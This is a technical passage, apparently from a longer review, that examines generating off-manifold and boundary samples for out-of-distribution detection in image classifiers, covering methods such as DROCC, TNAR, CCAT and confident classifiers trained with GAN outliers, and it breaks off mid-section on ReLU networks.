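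They suggest that isotropic noise may be especially harmful in out-of-distribution detection, because its tangent part blurs the density along the surface. Their MNIST experiment used only isotropic noise, so it doesn't test this. The concern is reasonable for a density estimator, since the blur dσ² stays the same however large D is. It matters less for off-manifold samples made with a step of fixed length β, because the tangent part of the step is typically only β√(d/D), or about 0.1 for the longest published step on MNIST.

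Tangent noise can also be harmless when it makes up a large share of the total. *LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) splits the density of isotropic Gaussian noise into a tangent factor and a normal factor. The tangent part moves points along the surface, where there are already other points, so it barely changes the density there. The normal part spreads points into empty space. For small noise of strength δ, the density at a surface point is therefore roughly proportional to δ^(d−D), where d is the dimension of the surface and D is the dimension of the surrounding space. In a plane, for instance, doubling the noise leaves the density unchanged in the middle of a filled square, halves it on a line segment and quarters it at a single point. *LIDL* uses this rate of change to estimate d.

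A result from Berenfeld and colleagues seems less favourable to isotropic noise. They prove that both kinds of noise produce a density of the same smoothness class around the surface. For noise of length up to δ, the result holds for normal noise if δ is below the reach τ, but for isotropic noise it requires δ < τ/32. The reach for MNIST is at most about 1.5, so the isotropic limit would be at most about 0.047, which is shorter than the shortest published step. However, this condition is only sufficient, and it also has to cover low-dimensional spaces, where isotropic noise has a large tangent part, so it doesn't show that longer isotropic steps fail in 784 dimensions.

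### Covering the normal space

Vernekar and colleagues treat the number of normal dimensions as an intuitive measure of how many samples a classifier needs. Stepping in both directions along each of 776 perpendicular normals would produce 1,552 samples per image, or about 93 million for the MNIST training set. At one byte per pixel, these would fill 73 gigabytes.

Even those 1,552 samples would leave most of the normal space far from any sample. A randomly chosen normal direction is typically about 83 degrees from the nearest one. Having a sample within 60 degrees of every normal direction would require about 10⁵⁰ samples per image. Covering the normal space is therefore much harder than one would expect from the number 776, and full coverage in this sense is impossible.

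Yet Vernekar and colleagues found a few samples per image to be enough. They cite their detection results as evidence but did not compare different numbers of samples. A plausible reason is that similar images have similar normal spaces, so a classifier can apply what it learns near one image to others. Each digit has thousands of training images, so even one random direction per image gives several times as many directions as the normal space has dimensions.

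A less encouraging explanation is that random normal directions all look much alike. Each spreads a small change over the whole image, like faint static, so a classifier that detects this static can reject nearly all the resulting images without learning anything about other defects.

For example, a smudge in a 5 by 5 pixel patch of background is also a normal direction if the decoder always leaves that patch black. A smudge of length 1 changes each of its 25 pixels by 0.2, or about 51 brightness levels, and is easy to see. A random normal step of the same length changes a typical pixel by only 0.036. The chance that the random step points within 60 degrees of the smudge is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Random sampling therefore misses almost every localised defect, including stray marks and missing pieces of a stroke.

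Vernekar and colleagues also plot samples for data on a sphere in three dimensions, and these samples surround the data well. Each point on the sphere has only two unit normals, one pointing in and one pointing out, so a couple of samples cover them. The plots are therefore little evidence of good coverage in 776 dimensions.

If the likely defects are known, one can choose directions by hand. For example, one can draw a smudge, remove its tangent part and rescale the rest to length β, which takes no more work than sampling a random normal. Otherwise, one can use the detector to guide the choice.

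### Following the detector's gradient

Suppose a detector gives every input a familiarity score, and let g be the gradient of that score at the image x. A short normal step βv changes the score by about β(g·v). The increase is largest, at β‖g_N‖, when v points along g_N, the normal part of g. A step of the same length along a random normal typically changes the score by only about 1/√776, or 1/28, as much, and half the time it lowers the score. So a step of length 0.036 along g_N can raise the score about as much as a typical random step of length 1 changes it.

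The gradient usually has a tangent part, which may be large. Suppose the only tangent is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (3, 0.4, 0.3). Following the gradient would move the image mostly along the surface. Removing the tangent part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, so the best unit normal is (0, 0.8, 0.6).

The gradient changes as the image moves, so a longer step needs several rounds:

1. Compute J at the code of x, and use a QR decomposition to replace its columns with perpendicular unit tangents, the columns of a matrix Q.
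2. Draw a random unit normal v and set h = βv.
3. Run the detector on x + h and compute the gradient g of its loss for the label "reject". This loss is high when the detector accepts the input.
4. Remove the tangent part: g_N = g − QQᵀg.
5. Replace h with h + ηg_N/‖g_N‖, where η is a small step size.
6. Rescale h to length β, and go back to step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The result is x + h. Adding two normal vectors or rescaling one gives another normal vector, so h stays in the normal space. The base image stays fixed, so J has to be computed only once. Each round then takes one forward and one backward pass through the detector. Running the search from several random starts reduces the risk of stopping at a local maximum. Tangent-normal regularisation, a training method covered in the next section, uses a relaxed version of this search.

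The projection in step 4 matters much more here than for random directions. Without it, the easiest way to make x + h look familiar may be to turn h along the surface, where x + h is another real digit. Training on that example would teach the detector to reject real data.

Missing latent dimensions cause the same problem even with the projection, because some directions of real variation are then counted as normal directions. A random step lies mostly outside these false normal directions, but a searched step could lie almost entirely within them, because a good detector accepts real variation and the search favours steps that the detector accepts. Erring towards too many latent dimensions is therefore even more important for a searched step than for a random one.

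### DROCC, a search without a manifold model

*DROCC* (Deep Robust One-Class Classification; Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar search but no decoder. It learns to separate one familiar class from everything else. It assumes the familiar data lie on a well-sampled, low-dimensional surface that is locally close to flat, so most points more than a small distance r from every training example should be anomalous.

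Ideally, the generated anomalies would be at least r from every training example. Checking this is expensive, so the method checks only the distance from the example it started with:

r ≤ ‖h‖ ≤ γr

These points form a shell around the training example. After initial training on familiar data alone, the method draws a random h for each example, moves it along the gradient of the loss for the label "anomalous", and rescales h whenever the resulting point leaves the shell. It then trains the network to accept the original and reject the altered version. Goyal and colleagues usually set γ = 2, but they used γ = 1 for images, which fixes the length of h just as β does.

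In the DROCC experiments, each feature is scaled to have a standard deviation of one, and r works best near √D/2. A step of this length changes a typical feature by half a standard deviation. The longest step Vernekar and colleagues take changes an MNIST pixel by only about 0.12 of the overall standard deviation of pixel values, so DROCC searches for anomalies considerably farther from the data.

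The table compares DROCC with Deep SVDD, which learns features that place familiar data near one point and flags inputs whose features are far from it. The image rows are averages over ten classes, each treated in turn as the familiar one.

| Data | Measure | DROCC | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | AUROC | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Brain recordings, epileptic seizures | AUROC | 98.2% | 94.8% |
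| Recordings of the spoken word "Marvin" | AUROC | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| Thyroid measurements | F1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Heart rhythm measurements | F1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Abalone measurements | F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

These solid gains span quite different kinds of data, including colour photographs, which Vernekar and colleagues did not try. But GEOM, a detector that learns to recognise how an image has been flipped or rotated, did better than DROCC on photographs, averaging 86.0% on CIFAR-10. DROCC beat GEOM, by 71.6% to 69.1%, only when Goyal and colleagues added flips and small rotations to the data.

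A second experiment by Goyal and colleagues is closer to the purpose of off-manifold inputs. They trained detectors to accept handwritten 0s and reject 1s, then tested whether the detectors also rejected 0s with half the pixels masked. With the threshold set to accept 3% of the inputs it should reject, an ordinary classifier recognised 54% of genuine 0s. Adding DROCC's generated anomalies to the training raised this to 98.2%. Examples found by search can therefore help a detector reject inputs near the data, even though the search was not designed to produce masked digits.

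DROCC's shell includes tangent directions, so the search could in principle find familiar data. Goyal and colleagues report that it didn't in practice, and they gave the generated examples a lower weight in case it did. The geometry suggests it rarely would, because a random starting direction in a high-dimensional space is already almost normal. On CIFAR-10, √D/2 is about 28 and each gradient step is at most 0.1 long, so turning h by 45 degrees would take more than 200 steps in a consistent direction. Yet moving only 0.5 along the gradient changes the detector's score as much as the whole random vector typically does, so the search can change the score a great deal while h remains mostly random.

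This protection disappears when the familiar data vary in most of the available directions. Goyal and colleagues showed this with ten-dimensional data in which two coordinates traced a sine wave and the other eight were random noise. The data therefore varied in nine of the ten dimensions, and DROCC learned an inaccurate boundary. Their remedy, DROCC–LF, uses some known anomalies to learn which coordinates matter. It recovered the wave almost perfectly and, in the masked-digit experiment, raised the share of genuine 0s recognized to 99.4%. A search restricted to the normal space might solve the same problem without known anomalies, but only if the decoder had learned to reproduce both the noise and the wave.

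Known anomalies can also help with tuning. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024) applied DROCC to particle collisions. The physicists trained it only on ordinary background events, but measured its performance on known signals to stabilise the training and choose its settings. Vernekar and colleagues also used real unfamiliar images for tuning, so neither study shows that generated examples can fully replace real ones.

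## Whether an off-manifold input is out of distribution

The sixth premise is that an image moved along a normal direction is out of distribution. Geometry alone can't settle this, because researchers use "out of distribution" for several properties, and a normal step guarantees only one of them. Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier to reject Fashion-MNIST images displaced along a normal, while another group trained theirs to give such images their original label. Both groups reported better results than most competing methods.

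### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

An input x can be unfamiliar to a classifier in at least four senses:

- x is off the manifold if its distance from the data manifold is greater than zero.
- x is outside the support of the data if real data have zero probability of falling within some small ball around it.
- x is in a low-density region if the probability density at x is below a chosen level, such as the level that 95% of real data exceed.
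- x is of an unknown class if its correct label is not one of the n labels that the classifier can give.

If the data lie exactly on the manifold, any input off it is outside the support of the distribution, where the density is zero. An input on the manifold can also be out of distribution. For example, a 1 that leans at 80 degrees may lie on the manifold of 1s even though nobody writes 1s that way. An input's class is a separate matter because it depends on what people call the input, regardless of how often it occurs.

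None of the four is quite the same as being out of distribution, which depends on an input's source. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two changes of source. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but keeps their labels, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones. A semantic shift introduces new classes. They also note that an input in a low-density region need not indicate a shift, since every distribution produces some rare inputs.

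The table applies the four notions to a classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4.

| Input | Off the manifold of 0–4 | Outside the support | Low density | Unknown class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 with faint background noise | yes | only if real scans lack such noise | only if such noise is rare | no |
| A shape halfway between a 2 and a 3 | only if nobody writes it | only if nobody writes it | yes | debatable |
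| A clean 7 | usually | usually | usually | yes |
| A letter | yes for K, no for O | yes for K, no for O | yes for K, no for O | yes |

The noisy 3 is outside the support of MNIST in a technical sense. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) points out that some background pixels in such datasets never vary, so an image that changes them has zero probability. If the scanner had added a little noise, the same image would be inside the support, and people would call it a 3 in either case.

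A shape halfway between a 2 and a 3 may be on or off the manifold, depending on how it is made. Averaging the pixels of the two digits gives something like a double exposure, which is off the manifold. A single pen stroke that could be either digit is probably on it, in a sparsely populated region. A good classifier should be unsure of the label, but Li and colleagues stress that being unsure of the label is different from being unsure whether the input is familiar. Ambiguous digits occur in ordinary data, and a classifier that was not trained on 7s may confidently mislabel a clean 7. In one of their tests, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it did not have to learn to tell cats from dogs. A score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the training data distinguished dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where chance is 50%.

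The inputs from an unknown class can all look like the training data. For example, the letter O is an unknown class for a model trained only on handwritten digits. But a handwritten O is often identical to a 0, so no detector that sees only the image can reject the letter and accept the digit.

### What a normal step can produce

Of these four inputs, a random normal step produces only the noisy 3, which is also the only one whose correct label is among the classifier's training classes. The closest MNIST images of different classes that Risse and colleagues found are separated by three times the longest published step, so no published step from a known digit reaches a clean 7. Even the midpoint between those two images is 1.5 times that step from each. A letter that clearly differs from every digit is presumably out of reach too.

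Training on such inputs could still be useful if it tightened the classifier's boundary enough to exclude other unfamiliar inputs. The results of Vernekar and colleagues are mixed. They trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4 with both off-manifold samples and on-manifold boundary samples. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs (FPR95), it accepted 3.7% of letters, compared with 25.3% for an ordinary classifier judged by its highest class score. But it accepted 23.0% of the digits 5 to 9, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary classifier. On a similar split of Fashion-MNIST, their method accepted 19.7% of unfamiliar images and the ordinary classifier 73.5%, but most of the unfamiliar classes were shoes and bags, which look very different from the familiar tops, trousers and dresses.

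The classifier accepts only 3.7% of letters, even though O, I and Z often look just like 0, 1 and 2 and make up 3 of the 26 letters, or about 12%. If all letters are equally common in the test set, the classifier has probably also learned other differences between the digit and letter collections, such as line thickness.

### On-manifold boundary samples

Vernekar and colleagues add a second kind of sample because displacing images along the normals does nothing to mark where the data end along the surface itself. They make these on-manifold boundary samples separately for each class:

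1. Encode every training image of the class.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the codes, which together define a Gaussian distribution.
3. Measure how far each code z is from the mean with the Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)), which counts distance in standard deviations and so allows for directions in which the codes vary more.
4. Find the distance r that includes 95% of the training images. The codes at exactly this distance form an ellipsoid.
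5. Draw random codes from the surface of the ellipsoid and decode them with the class label.

In the earlier example of 1s that vary only in slant and thickness, suppose the codes are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 for slant and 0.5 for thickness. In two dimensions r is 2.45, so the ellipsoid is an ellipse that reaches 2.45 in the slant direction and 1.22 in the thickness direction. A sample at one end of the slant axis is a steeply slanted 1 of average thickness. None of the samples has a smudge, because the decoder can't produce one. As expected, the published samples mostly alter the digit or garment itself.

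The ellipsoid's boundary is fairly close to most of the training data. For Gaussian codes in 8 dimensions, r is 3.94, and half of all training images lie beyond 2.71. By construction, 5% of real images lie outside the ellipsoid, or about 3,000 of MNIST's 60,000. The classifier must accept these images but reject boundary samples, which are closer to the centre. An on-manifold boundary sample is therefore in a low-density region, but it is usually within the support of the data and usually has a known class.

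The Gaussian assumption is also questionable. Vernekar and colleagues defend it by saying that they fit a separate Gaussian to each class and that the samples improved detection substantially. Fitting by class helps, and VAE training pushes codes towards a Gaussian shape. But better detection doesn't show that the codes are Gaussian, since almost any surface that encloses most of them would put some samples near the edge.

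Classes with several styles are the clearest problem. In the earlier example of 7s with and without a crossbar, suppose the two styles have codes near −2 and 2 on one axis, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted Gaussian peaks at 0, where there are hardly any real 7s, and the boundary falls at about ±2.8. No sample lands in the gap between the styles, so the classifier never learns to reject the half-formed crossbars that the decoder produces there. Fitting a mixture of several Gaussians to each class would be an obvious improvement. The decoder also stretches some regions more than others, so density among the codes differs somewhat from density among the images. GPND corrects for this stretching, but this method does not.

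### Training a classifier to ignore normal perturbations

The main objection to treating off-manifold samples as out of distribution is that a 3 moved slightly off the manifold is still a 3. In *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) use this view to train a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They assume that each observed image is a point on the manifold plus independent noise, so a good classifier should give the same output when only the noise changes.

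Yu and colleagues start from virtual adversarial training (VAT), which finds the small perturbation that changes a classifier's output most, then trains the classifier so that its output changes less under that perturbation. VAT needs no label because it compares the classifier's output with and without the perturbation. However, it treats all directions alike. They found that a CIFAR-10 image often has a nearer neighbour in another class than in its own, so an output that stays constant in every direction would be wrong. Their method, TNAR, treats tangent and normal perturbations separately.

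Let F(x, r) be the difference between the classifier's output at x and at x + r. It is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so for small r

F(x, r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to r. Multiplying a random vector by H again and again turns it towards the direction of greatest change. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a VAE, or another generative model that provides tangents, on all the images.
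2. Search for the worst tangent perturbation r∥ = Jη. Each round computes JᵀHJη, solves a linear system in JᵀJ by conjugate gradients, and rescales the resulting η. At the end, scale r∥ to length ε₁.
3. Search for the worst normal perturbation r⊥ in pixel space, and scale it to length ε₂.
4. Update the classifier to reduce its error on the labelled images plus F(x, r∥) and F(x, r⊥), with a further term that favours decisive predictions.

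Step 3 should require Jᵀr = 0, but Yu and colleagues consider that too expensive. They require r to be at right angles to only one tangent direction, the r∥ from step 2, and they enforce even this through a penalty by maximising

½ rᵀHr − λ(r∥ᵀr)²

Each product with H takes two backward passes through the network, regardless of image size. The relaxation excludes the tangent direction that affects the output most, but the search can still return the tangent direction with the next largest effect. For example, suppose H is diagonal with entries 5, 4 and 1, and the first two axes are tangent. Then r∥ lies along the first axis. With a strong enough penalty, the relaxed search returns the second axis, although only the third is normal. Enforcing the exact condition may still be computationally feasible, since the normal projection described earlier uses the same kind of solver as step 2.

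The first test of TNAR used two concentric circles with radii of 0.9 and 1.1. The classifier received three labelled points per circle and 3,000 unlabelled ones. The error was 33.0% with labelled points alone and 23.8% with VAT. TNAR reduced it to 12.5% with tangents from a rough autoencoder and 9.9% with the true tangents, or to zero with the term for decisive predictions added. Accurate tangents clearly matter here, where the two classes are only 0.2 apart.

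The next table gives error rates on real images without data augmentation. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and the tangents come from a VAE.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 27.7% | 14.5% | 4.3% | 13.2% |
| Tangent term only | 26.5% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| Normal term only | 27.8% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
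| Both terms (TNAR) | 23.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% | 12.1% |

Adding the normal term to the tangent term lowers the error in every column, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points. With augmentation, TNAR's error on CIFAR-10 was 8.9%, compared with 10.6% for VAT. Training a classifier to ignore roughly normal perturbations therefore makes it more accurate on ordinary images, which is evidence against the idea that such perturbations turn an image into something else. The evidence is indirect because the test images were not displaced and the relaxed search may have found some tangent perturbations.

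The conflict with Vernekar and colleagues is sharpest on Fashion-MNIST, where they train a classifier to reject normal steps of 0.1 to 1.0. Using VAE tangents, Yu and colleagues chose normal perturbations of length 0.05 for 100 and 200 labels and 6.0 for 1,000 labels. The individual values are unlikely to mean much, since they came from a random search judged on only 100 validation images. A length of 6.0 is also three times the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues found between two classes, so a classifier can't be right to ignore every normal step of that length.

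### Adversarial examples that leave the manifold

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. If the alteration moves an image off the manifold but people still recognise it, that supports the view that the label should stay the same.

Stutz and colleagues tested this on letters from 1,000 typefaces, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they generated these images with a known decoder, they could find the point on the true manifold nearest to an adversarial example. For ordinary adversarial examples, that point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same for handwritten letters, using the 50 nearest neighbours of each image to approximate the manifold.

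High dimension explains part of this result, since even a random direction has only about 6% of its squared length in the 50-dimensional space spanned by those neighbours. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* provides a better test because it uses circles in a plane, which have only one normal direction. It found that 88% of adversarial perturbations were within 10 degrees of the normal, compared with the 11% expected for random directions, so attacks do seem to favour the normals.

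Stutz and colleagues also searched along the manifold, by altering the latent code instead of the pixels. The adversarial examples they found there behaved like ordinary classification errors and became rarer with more training data. More data did not have the same effect on adversarial examples made by altering pixels. They require that a change on the manifold leave the original label the most probable one under the data distribution. This rule can't be applied off the manifold, where every class has zero density and the probability of a label is therefore undefined (zero divided by zero). Deciding whether a 3 moved off the manifold is still a 3 requires human judgement or an assumption about noise, because the data alone can't determine it.

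Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, use human judgement to define an off-manifold attack as one that changes the classifier's answer but not a person's, such as minor changes to the background of a handwritten 5 that make a network classify it as a 3. For networks with two layers, they prove that the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks as the codimension D − d grows. In their model, each cluster of data has a constant offset in the normal directions. The network learns to use this offset to help classify inputs, and an attacker can alter it.

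Normal directions can cause errors even without such an offset. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that standard training leaves a network sensitive to directions in which the data never vary. For example, suppose a classifier computes x₁ + 3x₂ and chooses a class by the sign. If x₂ is zero in all the training data, training does not change its initial weight of 3. The point (1, 0) scores 1, but moving it by 0.4 to (1, −0.4) lowers the score to −0.2 and changes the class. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the problem. Haldar and colleagues argue that these leftover weights would fade if training ran to convergence, so they regard the offset as the more basic cause.

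*GeoDetect* (2026) studies models that represent images and text in a shared feature space. In these models, attacked images had features with unusually large components in directions that clean images rarely use. This is consistent with motion off the manifold of clean features. *GeoDetect* uses this displacement to detect attacks, so leaving the manifold is a reason to reject an image even though a person would still recognise it.

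Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole region that a classifier assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They started from random noise and adjusted each image until a CIFAR-10 network was that confident. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. The starting noise already had nearly full dimension, so the high figure mainly shows how little the noise had to change. This is still a serious problem because the confident region extends in almost every normal direction. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions withstood attacks better, but even the best networks had regions with far higher dimension than natural images.

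These findings support both sides. A classifier should still recognize a 3 after a faint perturbation along a normal direction, but it should eventually lose confidence as the image moves away from the data.

### The cost of learning to reject

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) treats adversarial examples as an artificial covariate shift, which changes an input's appearance but not its content. A classifier should usually classify such inputs correctly and reject those with a semantic shift. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that training for rejection often makes a classifier worse at recognising noisy images of known classes.

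CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained to reject photographs of things outside the CIFAR-10 classes, then tested for accuracy on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, refers to images of unknown classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples to reject | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Spread scores evenly over classes on rejected examples | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
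| Separate familiar and rejected examples by an energy score | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| DUL, the method of Zhang and colleagues | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Clean accuracy hides the problem, since it hardly changes. For the method in the second row, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error for noisy images:

error ≥ C − √2 · (L − log K)^½ − 2Δ

Here K is the number of classes, C is a constant, and L is the average loss on inputs of unknown classes. L is smallest, at log K, when the classifier assigns equal probability to all K classes on these inputs, so better rejection raises the limit. The quantity Δ measures how differently classifiers can behave on noisy images and on images of unknown classes. If Δ is large, the limit is too low to matter. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on noisy images fell only a tiny amount, but the gain in detection was also small.

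The theorem does not directly cover a classifier with a separate reject class, but the conflict is more direct if that class is trained on off-manifold samples. As the previous section explained, a random normal step is almost the same as faint random noise, so the classifier is trained to reject noisy versions of the known classes. Vernekar and colleagues report that accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST. They did not test noisy images of the known classes, where the conflict should reduce accuracy.

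### Reconciling the two aims

One option is to set a threshold on β, so that the classifier keeps the label for shorter steps and rejects longer ones. *GeoDetect* assumes something similar in feature space, where clean inputs lie within a distance α of the manifold and attacked ones lie beyond a larger distance γ. In pixel space, a single threshold is hard to justify because steps of equal length can look very different. People could probably still read a digit under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, which has a length of about 8.4, but a shorter step that adds a stray mark could turn a 3 into an 8. By human standards, all the published random steps are therefore too short to warrant rejection, but a localised change of the same length might warrant it.

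A noise model gives a more principled threshold for whether an input is out of distribution. Suppose a scanner adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 776 normal directions. The total length of the noise then averages about 0.279, with a standard deviation of only 0.007. Moving a real scan by 0.1 in a normal direction increases its typical distance from the manifold to 0.296, which is already unusual. Moving it by 0.3 increases that distance to 0.41, which the scanner's noise would practically never produce. In high dimensions, even a modest extra displacement can therefore put an input out of distribution in the strict sense.

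But the noise model doesn't determine the class, so the image is still a 3. The model also has to fit the equipment. A different scanner would have a different threshold, and MNIST's constant background pixels don't fit Gaussian noise at all. The sixth premise is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about the source of an input than as a claim that the input has no valid label.

A third approach is to keep the label but lower the confidence. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, search for a perturbation δ that makes the classifier confident in a wrong class. They then train it towards a mixture of the correct label and an even spread over all K classes. The weight on the correct label is

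(1 − min(1, m/ε))^ρ

where m is the largest change to any pixel and ε is the largest change they allow in training. On MNIST they set ε = 0.3 and ρ = 10. At m = 0.03, the weight is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the target confidence in the correct digit is 0.35 + 0.65/10, or about 41%. The label survives, but the confidence falls so steeply that a system with a strict threshold would reject the image.

The next table compares this method, CCAT, with ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to give attacked images their original label with full confidence. All rows except the first and last show error rates among the images the classifier accepts, with a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images.

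| MNIST test | Normal training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images, none rejected | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Attack used in training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| New attack, total length up to 3 | 100% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | 32.8% | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| Altered random images accepted | 100% | 100% | 0% |

CCAT generalises much better than adversarial training to changes it did not train on. It also gave low confidence along most of the path between a 2 and a 7, which is the right behaviour for the halfway shape in the earlier table, while adversarial training stayed confident there. The result for corruptions is less informative about noisy 3s, because the error rate covers only accepted images and can fall just because the classifier rejects more of them. On CIFAR-10, CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial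 training against the attack used in training, with an error of 68.4% against 62.7%.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) identifies another weakness of CCAT. CCAT calibrates the score of the true class during training, but the true class is unknown at test time, so the system has to rely on the highest score. That score may not be calibrated, especially when the classifier is wrong.

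Low confidence also doesn't show whether a digit is ambiguous or is clear but has an unfamiliar background. DUL, the method in the last row of the CIFAR-10 table, separates the two cases by having the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Evidence of (90, 5, 5) and of (18, 1, 1) both give the first class a probability of 90%, but the total evidence is 100 in the first case and 20 in the second. DUL trains the network to reduce the total evidence on unfamiliar inputs without changing the class probabilities. The network could then still label a noisy 3 as a 3 while warning that the input is unfamiliar.

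A reject class can provide something similar if the other scores are divided by their sum. For example, if an image scores 0.90 for rejection, 0.08 for a 3 and 0.02 for all other digits together, it is unfamiliar but has an 80% chance of being a 3 if it is a digit. However, Vernekar and colleagues give every off-manifold sample only the reject label, so their training does not ensure that the remaining scores are accurate for a displaced image.

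## Training a classifier to reject off-manifold inputs

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) used a GAN to generate outliers near the data and trained a classifier to be unsure about them. Two years later, Vernekar and colleagues generated the outliers with a conditional VAE instead, and gave the classifier an extra class to put them in. Their classifier was much better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar grey-scale image, but they left out the controls that would show which change mattered.

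### The confident classifier

The classifier of Lee and colleagues has no reject class. It should be confident on familiar images and spread its scores evenly over the known classes on everything else. Training minimises

E_in[−log P(y|x)] + λ · E_out[KL(U ‖ P(·|x))]

E_in is an average over labelled training images, and E_out is an average over outliers. The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. In the second term, U gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the classifier's output is from that:

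KL(U ‖ P) = −log K − (1/K) · [log P(1) + … + log P(K)]

With ten classes, a probability of 0.91 for one digit and 0.01 for each of the others gives a divergence of 1.85, while equal probabilities give zero. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Lee and colleagues chose it from values between 0 and 2. After training, a detector rejects an input if the classifier's highest class probability for that input is below a threshold.

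Lee and colleagues used a small example to decide where the outliers should lie. Two classes formed clusters in the plane, and whether 100 outliers were enough depended on their positions. When the outliers came from a square with sides of length 100, the classifier was still overconfident in areas near the data. When they came from a square with sides of length 40, its confidence was low everywhere outside the data, including the outer parts of the larger square, which contained no training outliers. They concluded that the effect of outliers at the edge of the data might spread to the rest of the space.

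For images, a GAN supplies the outliers. Its second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. The full objective has four terms:

E_in[−log P(y|x)] + λ · E_G[KL(U ‖ P(·|x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

E_G is an average over generated images. The first term involves only the classifier. The classifier and the generator both lower the second term, the classifier by becoming less confident on the generated images and the generator by moving them to where the classifier's confidence is already low. The last two terms are the standard GAN loss. The discriminator raises them by distinguishing real images from generated ones, and the generator lowers the fourth by making images that the discriminator classifies as real. The GAN loss therefore pulls the generated images towards the data, while the second term keeps them out of regions where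 the classifier is confident, so if training goes well they settle at the edge of the data.

Each training round updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. Lee and colleagues state that this procedure always lowers the objective and must therefore converge, but that can't be true in general because the discriminator's updates raise the objective.

The objective doesn't force the generated images to spread around the whole edge of the data. A generator could do well by producing images only on one side, or only in the gap between two classes, where a classifier is unsure anyway. Lee and colleagues tried adding a term that penalises similarity between generated images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the term lowered FPR95 from 60.9% to 50.9% on LSUN scenes but raised it from 74.6% to 86.8% on house numbers, so they left the term optional.

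Even without that term, their method improved on an ordinary classifier in every test. On LSUN scenes, FPR95 fell from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 53.7% to 1.1% for a house-number classifier. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. However, they tuned the settings separately for each set of unfamiliar images, using 1,000 images from that set, which a system in real use couldn't do.

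Their experiments with real images as outliers are a better test of whether the effect spreads to other kinds of outliers. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers also rejected nearly all other photographs and noise. But a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers accepted only 0.2% of house numbers and 89.5% of LSUN scenes, slightly more scenes than an ordinary classifier accepted. House numbers are rather alike, so they probably lie on only one side of the CIFAR-10 data.

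### Why confidence can return far from the data

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the paper that led to the reject class, that a classifier that is uncertain at the edge of the data need not be uncertain farther away. Their argument concerns ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with a step that replaces negative values with zero. Most image classifiers at the time were ReLU networks.

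A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. Anyone who moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a last region and stays in it. From there on, the raw score of class c, called its logit, changes at a constant rate:

z_c = s_c · t + b_c

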